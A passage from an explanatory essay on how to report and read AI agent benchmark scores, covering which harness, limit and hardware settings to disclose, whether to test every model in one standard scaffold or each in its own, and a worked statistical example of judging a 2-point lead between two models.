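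| Harness and scaffold versions, prompts, tools and handling of long conversations | setting 99.9% from one harness beside 7.8% from another |
| Every limit, what it counts and how many attempts reached it | taking a tight budget for a weak model |
| Attempts per sample, how the team combined them and the standard error | comparing the best of four attempts with a single one, or ranking models by chance |
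| Counts of errors, refusals, retries and missing samples, with the rule for each | taking a smaller denominator for a better model |
| Processors, memory guarantee, kill threshold, agents per machine and dates | crediting the model with the effect of a larger or quieter machine |
| All configurations tried and the rule for choosing one | treating the luckiest result as a typical one |
| Logs, or a table with one row per attempt | having to take the other nine items on trust |

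A team that uses Inspect can take most of the listed information from the log. The team should publish the actual values instead of writing "default settings".

A developer that reports thirty benchmarks may not have room for all ten items beside each score. The first four then belong in the table, because the cases above show that they can change a score by tens of points. The rest can go in an appendix that the table refers to.

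### One scaffold for every model or the best for each

A complete list of settings does not determine which scaffold a team should use. The team can either run every model in the same standard scaffold or run each model in the scaffold that suits it best, which is usually the one its developer built.

ARC Prize defends the standard approach because a shared interface gives a consistent comparison across providers, and because the foundation believes that a future general AI should be able to solve these games without special help. Epoch AI warns that an evaluator who customises the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark, and that the models that receive more of this attention will score higher. A small public scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is also much easier for another team to run than a commercial product that changes every week.

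OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 is the best argument on the other side. Its models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning, and they keep that reasoning when they run in OpenAI's products. A harness that deletes it after every move tests the models in a condition that few customers will meet. The resulting score was low, and the runs were slow and expensive. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and took about a quarter of the time with the Provider Adapter. A standard interface can therefore put one model at a disadvantage by removing something that it depends on and another model does not.

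A score from the best scaffold is clearly more informative for someone deciding which product to buy or judging how dangerous a model could be in skilled hands. But it is hard to tell whether a scaffold helps the model in general or only on the test. OpenAI says its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which is credible because they are general features of its API.

Astra's FrontierCode result is less clear. Astra received extra instructions for that benchmark, including one to avoid creating excessive test files. OpenAI says it took them from a similar text in its Codex product and did not optimise them for the test. However, the footnote mentions only Astra. On the main version of the benchmark, Astra's score of 53.3% is within a point of the scores of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and a few sentences of instructions could plausibly determine the order of three models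 that close together.

In the same announcement, OpenAI describes a compromise it used to compare how often different companies' models misbehave while using a computer. It chose a generic harness "for a fair comparison", but built it on the computer-use tools that OpenAI and Anthropic each offer in their APIs. All models run in the same loop, and each gets the kind of interface its developer designed.

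The best rule for ranking models seems to be to give each one the same tasks, tools, prompts and limits, plus the general features that its developer turns on for ordinary customers, such as retained reasoning. This rule excludes changes made for a single benchmark. A test of finished products can allow everything the product contains if the table names the product instead of the model.

Where money allows, it is safest to publish both a score from the model's own harness and one from the Standard harness, as ARC Prize now plans to do on its leaderboard. The two scores are useful only if other models are tested both ways too. A column that mixes the two kinds of score would repeat the problem of comparing 99.9% with 7.8%.

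### Reading a 2-point lead

Suppose a developer announces that its model A scored 62% on a benchmark of 500 agent tasks, ahead of a competitor's model B at 60%. The developer ran model A itself and copied B's score from the competitor's website. Both scores are for the same version of the benchmark and count only completed tasks.

The scaffolds are the first thing to check, because they can have the largest effect. Suppose model A ran in scaffold X and model B in scaffold Y, each built by that model's developer. An independent team then runs both models in both scaffolds.

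| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 57% |
| Model B | 63% | 60% |

The announced lead is the difference between the top left cell and the bottom right one. It is correct as a comparison of two products, but B scores higher than A in either scaffold. Readers can see this only if the other two cells are reported.

Now suppose both models had used the same scaffold and scored 62% and 60%. The denominator could still explain part of A's lead. If A's score is 305 out of 492 because it leaves out eight attempts that ended in errors, counting those as failures lowers it to 61%, while B's 300 out of 500 stays at 60%.

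Limits could favour A as well. If B ran out of tokens before reaching a correct answer in 5% of its attempts, and A in only 1%, a larger budget could raise B's score to as much as 65% and A's to no more than 63%. The developer would have to repeat at least the unfinished attempts with a larger budget to find out which model scores higher.

Differences between the two teams' machines can also affect the scores. In Anthropic's experiment, even moderate differences in container resources moved the score by almost 2 points, in addition to ordinary chance variation. A 2-point lead is also below the 3-point threshold under which Anthropic treats leads with scepticism. If A's developer also tried six effort levels and published the best result, that alone could raise A's score by up to about 1.8 points.

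Suppose a team runs models A and B on the same machines and in the same scaffold, at effort levels chosen beforehand, with no missing samples and almost no attempts reaching the limits. If it runs each model once and A leads by 2 points, that is weak evidence that A is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a third of such comparisons. If it runs each model eight times and the average gap is also 2 points, the 95% interval for A's lead is roughly 0.6 to 3.4 points. The team can then say that A is better than B on these 500 tasks in this setup. To claim that A is better at this kind of work in general, it would need the wider interval that allows for a different choice of tasks, and preferably results from a second scaffold.

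Most readers won't get all this information about a 2-point lead. They can still conclude that the two models are close on this benchmark, so they can often choose between them by price or speed.
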